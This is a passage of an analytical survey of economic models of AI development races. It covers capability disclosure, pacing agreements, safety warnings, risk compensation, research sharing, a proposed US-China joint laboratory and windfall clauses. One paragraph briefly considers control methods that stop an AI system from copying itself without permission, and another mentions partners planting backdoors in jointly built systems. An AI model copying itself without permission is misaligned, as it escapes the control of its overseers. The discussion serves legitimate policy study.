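Luck makes a close race less dangerous. Take two states that know they are exactly level and have both chosen safety level s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by k/4 times that amount. Winning is worth es more to it than losing. On the other hand, it wins half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

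(k/4) × es = 1/2, so s = 2/(ke).

With an enmity of 0.9, two equally advanced rivals choose a safety level of 0.44 when k is 5 and 0.22 when k is 10. If k is below about 2.2, they take full precautions, even though each knows the other is just as advanced. In the 2013 model, these rivals would take no precautions.

Solving the same payoffs for a state that is 0.6 ahead shows how much rides on the news that disclosure brings:

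| Decisiveness (k) | How often a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Catastrophe probability if the rivals are level | Catastrophe probability if one is 0.6 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 35% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 45% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Disclosure reassures rivals who learn they are far apart but alarms those who learn they are close. The alarm does less harm when luck helps decide who wins. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may keep gambling on a win, and sometimes it wins by luck.

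Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, disclosure reduces the risk when k, which measures decisiveness, is below 6. At that threshold, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Disclosure increases the risk above it, but only to a limited extent in this example. When luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private.

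The Cold War offers an example of each reaction. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles of its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of this rush. Disclosure had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, also in October 1957. The launch showed Washington that it was narrowly behind in a race it had not made a priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

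In both episodes, rivals reacted to what they believed about each other. Neither episode shows how many precautions anyone dropped, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, not to test it. The missile case also shows that a treaty would have to verify capability claims, because a false boast can start a race when the truth would have calmed rivals.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low for a novel technology and high when each new product is a version of the last. It can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and spending and secrecy both increased. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models,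 citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Developers now release improved versions of existing models every few months. The race has probably become more decisive by the paper's criterion, which weakens the case for publishing capability levels.

The paper also assumes at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the risk rises whatever the states know, because each state bears fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

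### Models that rivals cannot see

Neither of these models includes an agreement that somebody could break. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can carry out its threat to race only after it sees its rival break the agreed pace. An extension assumes that a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag L, and that they stay hidden until then. A firm that cheats can race at speed 1 for the whole lag while its rival keeps to the safe speed, g. This gives the cheating firm a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps because both firms race from then on.

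The values that the paper uses elsewhere show how much delay in noticing cheating an agreement could tolerate. This example sets α to 2, β to 1 and g to 0.5, discounts the firms' future profits at a rate of 3, and holds the danger at 0.9 whenever capability is above the safety line. For each unit of initial profit, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 to a firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. The two options are worth the same if the rival takes 0.61 to notice, where 1 is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, and cheating is worth more if the rival takes any longer.

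At a danger of 0.6, the longest disclosure lag at which pacing can continue falls to 0.09. Below a danger of 0.5, the firms race even with full disclosure, and at 1 or above, pacing continues whatever the lag. Prompt disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. The model's unit of time has no calendar equivalent, so a treaty drafter cannot use these figures to work out how many weeks of secrecy are too many.

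Companies do keep models to themselves for a time. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the news site Axios drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI's power and human control. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on that story, reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models can be safely released. Some of the debate is about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did that, the lag between building a model and releasing it could become indefinite, and rivals would learn little about the frontier from products on sale. The sources are anonymous and their fears do not show how long the lag is, but they suggest that it could grow for reasons of safety as well as secrecy.

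Public comparisons cover only released models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. A follower that judged its position from this figure could be much further behind than it thought, since the closed developers may have better unreleased models.

Outside evaluators can see more, but their reviews take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after 15 July. If a leader only a few months ahead relied on such a review, it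 could lose most of its lead before learning of a breach.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes to close the gap by law. A developer could use a new model to help build a more capable one only after the public had had access to the new model for at least 90 days, whereas Amodei's waiting period would allow the model to stay secret. Rivals could therefore examine any model before it sped up its developer's research. The rule would not stop a company from training a better model in secret with the help of an older, public one. It would also put pressure on developers to release systems they considered dangerous, although a developer that withheld such a system could not use it to build a stronger one. Giving inspectors access would provide some of the same information without this pressure.

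### Warnings that give away progress

Other disclosures are hard to make without also revealing capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability in its own system. A public warning lets outsiders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. The competitor may speed up in response.

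In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the competitor gains by speeding up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 60%. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so only 18% of them issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. As a result, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. The competitor is then indifferent between speeding up and not, and speeds up after 61% of warnings. If the law forced every laboratory to publish its evidence, the share would return to 70% and the competitor would speed up every time.

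Rewards for public warnings can backfire in a similar way. In the example, a larger reward leads both kinds of laboratory to issue more warnings, but the competitor then accelerates after each warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

Adding a confidential way to warn the people who can fix the danger increases the reduction in accident probability from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points, even though confidential warnings reach fewer defenders. Some advanced laboratories use this option, and the competitor now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. About 31% of advanced laboratories report either publicly or confidentially, up from 18%. These inputs are invented, and the result assumes that the competitor never learns of a confidential report.

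There is some evidence that real competitors respond to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It is less clear whether competitors respond to safety warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its restricted-access programme for cybersecurity work, but that programme had existed since February, and Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. Anthropic had also published summaries of the model's test results, so competitors did not have to infer its ability from the warning alone.

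### What to disclose, when and to whom

Much of the disagreement arises because rivals can use information differently in each model. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor chooses its safety level once and has no agreement to enforce, so it can use information only to decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use information to respond to cheating. A duty to disclose capabilities is therefore risky on its own, though it helps if the projects turn out to be far apart or luck plays a large part in the race. It is more dependable when it supports an agreed limit on speed.

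A speed limit requires little disclosure. Each party has to know only whether the others are at or below the agreed level, which inspectors could answer with a yes or no. Projects could keep their exact distance from the limit confidential, which would avoid alarming rivals who are close, and they wouldn't need to reveal their training methods. Monthly reports from every project would be better than reports triggered by a discovery, because the timing of a triggered report would reveal that a discovery had been made.

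In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces lets its rival catch up, so both firms know that they are level, even if the agreement keeps their progress confidential. If the agreement then collapsed in a race where luck plays no part, they would be in the position where Armstrong and colleagues predict that firms take no precautions. The parties should therefore be slower to abandon a pacing agreement than one that only requires disclosure.

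Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. Ding suggests combining voluntary public warnings with compulsory evaluation records that an oversight body or outside evaluator holds in confidence. METR has already tried some of the rules such a body would need. When it assessed Anthropic's research, it was allowed to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A treaty body could report to rival governments on similar terms. It would also need the power to reveal a breach without the project's consent, since a project that had cheated would otherwise redact the proof.

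Timing is harder, because the two uses of disclosure conflict as AI advances. Open publication is safest early, when progress is uncertain and a small lead matters little. Later, close rivals have more reason to panic, but an agreement on pace also depends more on prompt information about hidden models. The parties could publish capability levels at first, then switch to more frequent confidential reports once systems reached an agreed level. They would have to set that level in advance, because a sudden request for secrecy would alert rivals that something had changed.

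## Sharing research and merging projects

A treaty could require projects to share their research as well as disclose their progress. They might share only their safety methods. A leader might also share other discoveries if the follower agreed to stay out of the most dangerous work. Or rivals might merge their projects and stop competing.

### How sharing makes safety cheaper

To make its system safer, a project has to find a method that works and then use it. Using it often makes the system slower to build or less capable. Sharing research reduces the work of finding a method. If a technique takes 50 researchers a year to discover, four projects would need 200 researcher-years to discover it separately but only 50 to discover it together. Each project would still face the delay or lost capability from using the method, unless the shared method happens to cause little of either.

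*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) proposes joint research as one of four ways to stop competition from eroding companies' safety work. The paper also argues that companies cooperate more readily when they have little to lose if others don't reciprocate. Sharing safety research meets this condition fairly well. A project that publishes a way to detect deception in its models can still use it if its rivals publish nothing, and it loses ground only if they use the method to move faster.

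A project that expects to receive its rivals' safety research may do less of its own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose safety spending protects every firm it supplies. When the provider spends more, the firms spend less on safety themselves, but total safety spending does not fall. This is some reason to think that sharing research would not reduce the total amount of safety work. Systems still might not become safer, because projects may respond to better safety methods by taking more risk.

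### When better safety methods don't reduce the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, the usual examples, it normally cancels only part of the safety benefit. In the safety-performance trade-off model, which Robert Trager and four co-authors set out in 2022, competition between AI developers can cancel all of it. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version with Trager, describes developers as choosing from a menu on which higher performance comes with more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also makes higher levels more attractive.

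A simplified case shows how this works. Two equal projects each choose a level of performance, and every 3 units of performance add one percentage point to the risk of disaster. A project's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. It gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise, so a project that chooses p against a rival's r expects

p/(p + r) × (1 − p/300).

Neither project can gain by changing its choice when both choose 100, which carries a 33% risk.

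Researchers then find a method that halves the danger at every level and share it with both projects. If both stayed at 100, the risk would drop to 17%. But each now has a reason to aim higher, as its expected payoffs show:

| | The rival stays at 100 | The rival goes to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| This project stays at 100 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| This project goes to 200 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Both go to 200, making the systems twice as capable as before the breakthrough but no safer, since the risk returns to 33%. Each project's expected value also returns to 0.33.

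The cancellation is exact only because of how the winner is determined in this example. In some versions of the original model, a breakthrough raises the total risk, although Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

The result changes when projects cannot easily increase performance, a limit that Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. If the boundary in the example were 150, both projects would stop there after the breakthrough, at a risk of 25%. If it were 80, both would already have been at the boundary before the breakthrough, and halving the danger would halve the risk, from 27% to 13%. Safety research is therefore most reliable at reducing risk when developers have already pushed performance as far as the technology allows. If they are holding back for safety, a small improvement may just lead them to hold back less.

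A treaty could also create a boundary. If the two projects had agreed not to exceed 100, and inspectors could enforce this, sharing the method would cut the risk from 33% to 17%. Shared safety research is therefore more valuable when capabilities are also limited. The draft treaties don't fully match this example, because they cap computation rather than performance, and some safety research lets developers get more performance from the same computation.

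Modeling Cooperation lists other cases in which sharing helps, such as when a method works only up to a certain level of performance. If the method in the example gave no protection above 100, a project that went higher would face the full original danger, so both projects would stay at 100. Giving a method to the leader alone can also reduce the risk, and helping the follower can too if the leader is at the performance boundary. Equal sharing is easier to negotiate than either of these, but it isn't always the safest.

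In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. They find that if rivals are avoiding the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. For example, two rivals might both refuse to deploy a system with a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If shared research cuts that chance to 10% and one side then deploys the system, the risk of disaster from it rises from zero to 10%.

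In their model, a follower's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are and how close it is to the leader. If hostility is moderate or the follower is weak, it avoids the risky technology until it catches up. If hostility is great and the gap is small, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Helping a follower catch up could therefore make the world safer in a close, very hostile race and more dangerous in a less hostile one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the claim about close, hostile races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, under three levels of private risk, and, as the title indicates, being behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. However, a laboratory game is very different from a government's decision, and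 no comparable evidence shows how strongly real AI developers compensate for better safety.

### Which research rivals could share

Safety and capability research overlap, which makes spending rules hard to audit and sharing research risky. A leader will hesitate to give a rival a method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer.

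*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperation in each of four research areas would advance capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

| Area | What rivals could work on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a training run used | Work on chips can expose hardware secrets, and a rival could build in a backdoor |
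| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, standards for protecting model weights | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, a shared computing cluster | The same tools and computers can serve capability research |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Techniques that reveal a model's full ability can also improve it |

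They consider verification and protocols the easier areas, without ruling out the others. They illustrate the difficulty with evaluations using the instruction to "think step by step". Testers use it to see the best a model can do, but it also improves performance on many tasks, and developers have built it into some of their reasoning models. Tests for bias or false statements are less sensitive to share than tests for hacking ability. To guard against backdoors, rivals could develop verification tools in the open and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

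Protocols and verification tools, the two easier areas, would do little to reduce the cost of making an AI system safe. Sharing protocols gives away few secrets because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification tools help enforce a treaty, which may be a better reason for rivals to develop them together than any reduction in that cost. A reliable way to control a very capable system would be worth far more than either, but it would be harder to share because a developer that could control such a system would have less reason to hold it back.

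Sharing a safety device with an enemy has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The links also didn't make a bomb more powerful. The closest AI equivalents would be methods that stop a system from doing something, such as copying itself without permission, and reveal little to a rival about how to build a better system.

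American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common country for foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors. A treaty would add most by covering unpublished work inside companies, where the most capable models are. It could start with reports of incidents and methods for restraining models, and leave out evaluation techniques that improve performance.

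### Discoveries in return for restraint

A leader could offer a follower technical discoveries that are more valuable than safety methods. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They show that such a pact can be self-enforcing without perfect monitoring. When technological supremacy brings large rewards, however, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

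A case much simpler than their model shows how both limits can arise. Suppose supremacy is worth 10, and each side loses 0.5 in a race because of the added danger. The leader can offer discoveries worth 4 to the follower, giving up an advantage worth 2. If the follower has a 30% chance of winning a race, it expects 10 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.5 from racing, so it prefers the discoveries. If the leader stopped sharing, it would gain 2 but lose 10 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.5 because the follower would start racing again, so the leader keeps sharing.

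| Follower's chance of winning a race | What the follower expects from racing (the package is worth 4) | What a renewed race costs the leader (the package costs 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | The leader stops sharing |
| 30% | 2.5 | 3.5 | The pact holds |
| 48% | 4.3 | 5.3 | The follower races |

With these numbers, the pact holds if the follower's chance of winning is between 15% and 45%. A weaker follower would still race, but the leader would stop sharing because it has too little to fear from that follower. A stronger follower wants more than the package is worth. If supremacy were worth only 1 instead of 10, no follower would have good enough odds to race, so no pact would be needed.

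Stafford and Trager think shared technology can work where a promise of money cannot, because the follower's ability to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. Suppose the leader pays the follower in instalments. The follower does no research on the forbidden technology while the leader continues, and its chance of winning a race falls from 30% to 10%. If the leader still owes 2, it saves 2 by stopping the payments and loses only 1.5 if the follower resumes racing. A follower that foresees this will return to the race while it still has a chance, or refuse the deal at the start. A leader that expects the follower to return soon has little reason to begin paying.

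Shared discoveries avoid this problem because the leader cannot take them back, and they can keep the follower's scientists skilled enough for the follower to re-enter the race. To do that, the shared research must be related to the technology the follower has given up. Agricultural research would be much like cash, while research too close to the forbidden technology would help the follower cheat.

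The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain of this type. States without nuclear weapons agree not to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Finke describes as an unprecedented degree of control by an international body at the time. A country with its own reactors and nuclear engineers is better placed to build a bomb if the bargain collapses, so sharing the technology preserves the threat in Stafford and Trager's model, along with the danger that the country will carry it out. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The treaty lets members withdraw if they cite extraordinary events, but the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

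According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, most scholars and policymakers want some regime to stop nuclear weapons spreading, but there is a robust debate about whether the existing one has done more harm than good, and critics object in particular to sharing peaceful technology in return for restraint. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but it is hard to know how many more would have them without the treaty, because alliances, cost and diplomatic pressure also discouraged states from acquiring them.

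An AI version might have China stay out of training above an agreed size while the United States shared smaller models, medical applications and ways to run AI more cheaply. Separating the shared technology from the restricted kind would be harder than separating reactors from bombs, because a technique that makes a small model more efficient will often work on a large one. The size of the American lead is also uncertain. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but no one has calculated whether seven months falls inside the workable range, and export controls or a Chinese breakthrough could push the lead outside that range.

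Stafford and Trager's pact covers whether the follower races and doesn't set how much either side invests in safety. A leader has more room for precautions when the follower is far behind, as the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests, but the pact doesn't oblige it to take any. If the discoveries it shares bring the follower closer, the leader may feel it has less room for precautions.

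### Publishing everything

Projects could publish all their capability research rather than only selected discoveries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that this would slow the race. In its model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. When they race, the takeoff again lasts 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A single rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Requiring each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety while the race continued would cut the risk only to 53.6%.

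If every laboratory published every capability finding immediately, all three would slow to the 69-month pace even without a rule requiring it. None could get ahead, so none would gain a larger prize by hurrying. Each would also bear the full danger of its own haste, because its discoveries would speed up the others too.

How much publication slows laboratories depends on why they hurry. In Gan's main case, one more month of delay at racing speed would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience for profits and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it causes would explain forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan assumes that competition for the prize explains the rest, and sets the strength of that competition to match. If laboratories instead hurry because they underestimate the danger, publication will slow them much less.

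Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this ideal. Findings come out late, companies hold some back, and foreign rivals can also read what is published. Partial openness might be worse than none, because it would bring competitors level while still allowing each to pull ahead in secret. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, level competitors take the fewest precautions. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) likewise find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. Projects that want to pool capability research may therefore need to pool nearly all of it, for example by merging.

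### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments merge a leading laboratory from each country. They suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, and call the merged laboratory OpenSeek. It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with the same model but far fewer copies would still be at a disadvantage.

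They reject disarmament because AI has too many civilian uses to give up. Scrapping nuclear missiles frees money for schools, but forgoing advanced AI means forgoing the medicines and wealth it might bring. They also doubt that either country would believe the other's promise to share its best model, since the other could hide a better one. If the joint laboratory is always the best in the world, each country knows that it has access to the frontier, so neither has to skimp on safety for fear of falling behind the other.

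*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) provides some support for merging. In its model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom, so consolidation can make people better off. But giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and whether this increases the danger depends on the size of the market. A joint laboratory with the budgets of two governments might be careful and still reach AGI very quickly.

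OpenSeek, a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, would still compete with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and others, and the plan depends on staying ahead of them. If a rival went faster by neglecting safety, the joint laboratory would have to speed up or lose its lead, the one feature that reassures both governments. It could adopt Gan's 69-month pace only if no outside developer could finish sooner.

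In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed solving this problem with a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, which would not cover narrower AI systems. With no lawful competitor, MAGIC could take as long as safety required. But the moratorium would be hard to enforce because, as with any cap on computation, chips could be hidden or smuggled. Their paper does not address whether the proposal is politically feasible.

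Members might also cheat on each other. Either government could copy the joint laboratory's newest model and improve it in a secret project. Because that project would start level with the laboratory, the other government might have too little time to respond, as in Gan's agreement game. A joint laboratory would therefore need inspectors to monitor chips outside it, and probably a cap on how many of those chips each member could keep. Goldstein and Salib would direct government investment into the laboratory, which would help, but they do not propose inspections.

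Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the two countries' researchers as an advantage. They argue that secrets spread at a Silicon Valley party hurt the company that loses them, but rivals who both benefit from joint progress should want ideas to spread. This is convincing as long as the partnership lasts. If it broke down, each side would leave with everything the other knew, and they would begin a new race as equals. Leaks to outsiders are more dangerous, since a single theft could give a terrorist group or a third country the world's most capable model. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could plant backdoors in systems that rivals build together.

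A merger would also concentrate power. Katzke and Futerman feared that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could overturn a democracy at home. Under joint control, each government would have a reason to stop the other from misusing the system, and Goldstein and Salib's equal division of computing power is meant to maintain the balance of power between them. These arrangements would not protect the rest of the world, which would face two superpowers with a shared monopoly. A single laboratory would also have no independent competitor, so if its researchers wrongly concluded that a system was safe, no one else would have the knowledge to contradict them. Members could reduce these dangers by sharing control more widely and by paying a separate group to look for faults.

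Large international projects tend to be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor built by countries including the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private start-ups are on track to overtake it. Delay would give members a reason to leave a joint AI laboratory that had promised them access to the most advanced AI, though it would do no harm if the laboratory had no competitors.

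Current politics are discouraging. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A government with this view will not readily give China a half share in its best laboratory. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

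In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. From their study of the plan in *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

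A joint computing cluster for safety research would be a more modest start. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could use one to test methods for verifying what chips are doing, and so learn whether shared machines are safe enough for their best models. The members would still be racing each other, and they would have to stop one another from using the cluster for capability research. But it could hold older models at first, and its failure would do far less damage than the collapse of a joint laboratory.

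## Sharing the winnings

A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second will take risks to come first. An agreement could leave companies free to compete but promise each a good part of the profits whoever won. Coming second would then cost a company less, so it could better afford another three months of testing.

A winner can share profits, for example by paying dividends or donating to charity. It can share access by letting others use its systems or giving them copies. It can also share control over how anyone uses the technology, for example by giving a rival government a veto over military uses.

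Losing companies and losing states want different things. Investors in a losing company have mostly lost money, which a share of the profits can replace. A losing state may fear that the winner will use its AI to attack or coerce it, and money does not remove that fear. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Justen argues that benefits might not be enough if the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced systems. China could worry that Washington would break its promise and keep sole control of the technology, leaving China with little in return for stopping. A losing state would therefore probably care most about control, and would value access mainly if it could use the technology to defend itself.

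### How large a share has to be

Lower enmity makes the leader safer in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. To find the average effect, take their public-information formula for the case in which the highest possible capability, µ, is at least as large as enmity:

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

With two teams and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this becomes

1 − 1/(3e) + (1 − e)³/(3e).

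Since (1 − e)³ = 1 − 3e + 3e² − e³, the two 1/(3e) terms cancel and leave an average catastrophe probability of

e − e²/3.

A direct calculation confirms this. A lead of D has probability density 2(1 − D), and the leader's risk is 1 − D/e for leads smaller than e and zero for larger ones. Averaging this risk over all leads gives e − e²/3.

The formula gives 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at an enmity of 0.5. It also shows how much of the prize the winner would have to give up. Suppose a losing team normally gets nothing, so enmity is 1. If the winner gives the loser a share S and keeps 1 − S, the loser gets S/(1 − S) times as much as the winner, and enmity falls to 1 − S/(1 − S).

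| Loser's share of the prize | Enmity | Average catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 56% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 42% |
| 43% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

A treaty that gave the losers only a small share of the prize would leave most of the risk in place. Giving them the first 20% lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points, while raising their share from 43% to 50% removes the remaining 23 points.

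What the winner shares matters as much as the amount. Suppose a state's enmity is 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from lost income and 0.6 from fear of the winner's power. The average risk is then 59%. Compensating the state for all its lost income would reduce enmity to 0.6 and the risk to 48%. Removing the fear without paying any compensation would reduce enmity to 0.2 and the risk to 19%. Nobody has measured how much of the enmity between the United States and China comes from each source, but a state that worries mainly about its security will not become much more careful in return for money.

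### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers, made before anyone has won, to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the clause to the 2013 model to examine whether it would also make the race safer.

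Each firm pledges a fraction t of the prize (the paper writes τ) to good causes. The money does not go to the losing firms, but they care somewhat about what it achieves. The paper measures this with donation enmity, d, which is 0 if a firm values donated winnings as highly as winnings it keeps and 1 if it considers them worthless. The clause multiplies enmity between the firms by

(1 − t)/(1 − td).

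In the earlier case, enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and expects a payoff of 0.25, while the follower expects 0.05. If donation enmity is 0.4 and the firms pledge half the prize, enmity drops to 0.5 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.4. If they pledge five-sixths, enmity drops to 0.2 and the leader takes full precautions. The leader then expects 0.67 and the follower 0.53. The leader does much better than before, even after giving away most of the prize, because it no longer has a 75% chance of destroying the prize.

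A firm would do even better if only its rivals signed, since it would benefit from the safer race and keep its winnings. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has pledged with one in which nobody has. Signing early also has a low expected cost, because most firms think such enormous profits are unlikely.

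Firms accept the clause more readily when the race is more dangerous. The last column of the table gives the least that firms could value donated winnings, relative to winnings they keep, and still agree to pledge the entire prize. The figures come from the paper's formulas and apply to firms that sign before they know anyone's capability.

| Race | Catastrophe probability without a clause | Lowest acceptable value of donated winnings |
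|---|---|---|
| Two firms, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 23% | 58% |
| Two firms, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 42% | 44% |
| Two firms, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 67% | 17% |
| Five firms, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 83% | 3% |

In the last race, each firm expects so little that it would give up nearly everything to make the race safe. This depends on the firms knowing the risk. A firm that put the risk at 5% when it was 83% would see the clause as a large tax with little in return. Bova and colleagues also warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to get signatures, because the negotiations might fail.

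Firms might want to leave once they learn how capable their rivals are. Bova and colleagues conclude that they rarely would, but the paper's condition supports this only for dangerous races. A leader that has pledged everything prefers to have the clause only if its safety level without it would be below 1 − d, which is 0.6 when donation enmity (d) is 0.4. In the first race in the table, the paper's main example, the leader's safety level would be above 0.6 72% of the time, compared with only 16% in the third race.

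A departure would do less harm to safety than these figures suggest. In the main example, 56% of leaders want to leave but are so far ahead that they would take full precautions without a clause. Another 16% want to leave but would accept a smaller pledge that still makes full safety their best choice. A leader that would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.8 needs to pledge only 29% of the prize. However, the good causes would lose most of their money, and so would rivals or other states if the clause had promised them a share.

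### Later models of a shared prize

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also finds that prize-sharing helps, but is much less hopeful that danger will make rivals cooperate. In Tan's model, two projects decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the system works safely with probability π. If it works, it is worth V, and the other project receives a share S of that value. If it fails, both projects lose D.

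A project that lets its rival deploy first suffers the same disaster if the system fails. The disaster therefore cancels out when a project compares going first with going second, and going first is better whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

But deployment brings the leader a positive expected return only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

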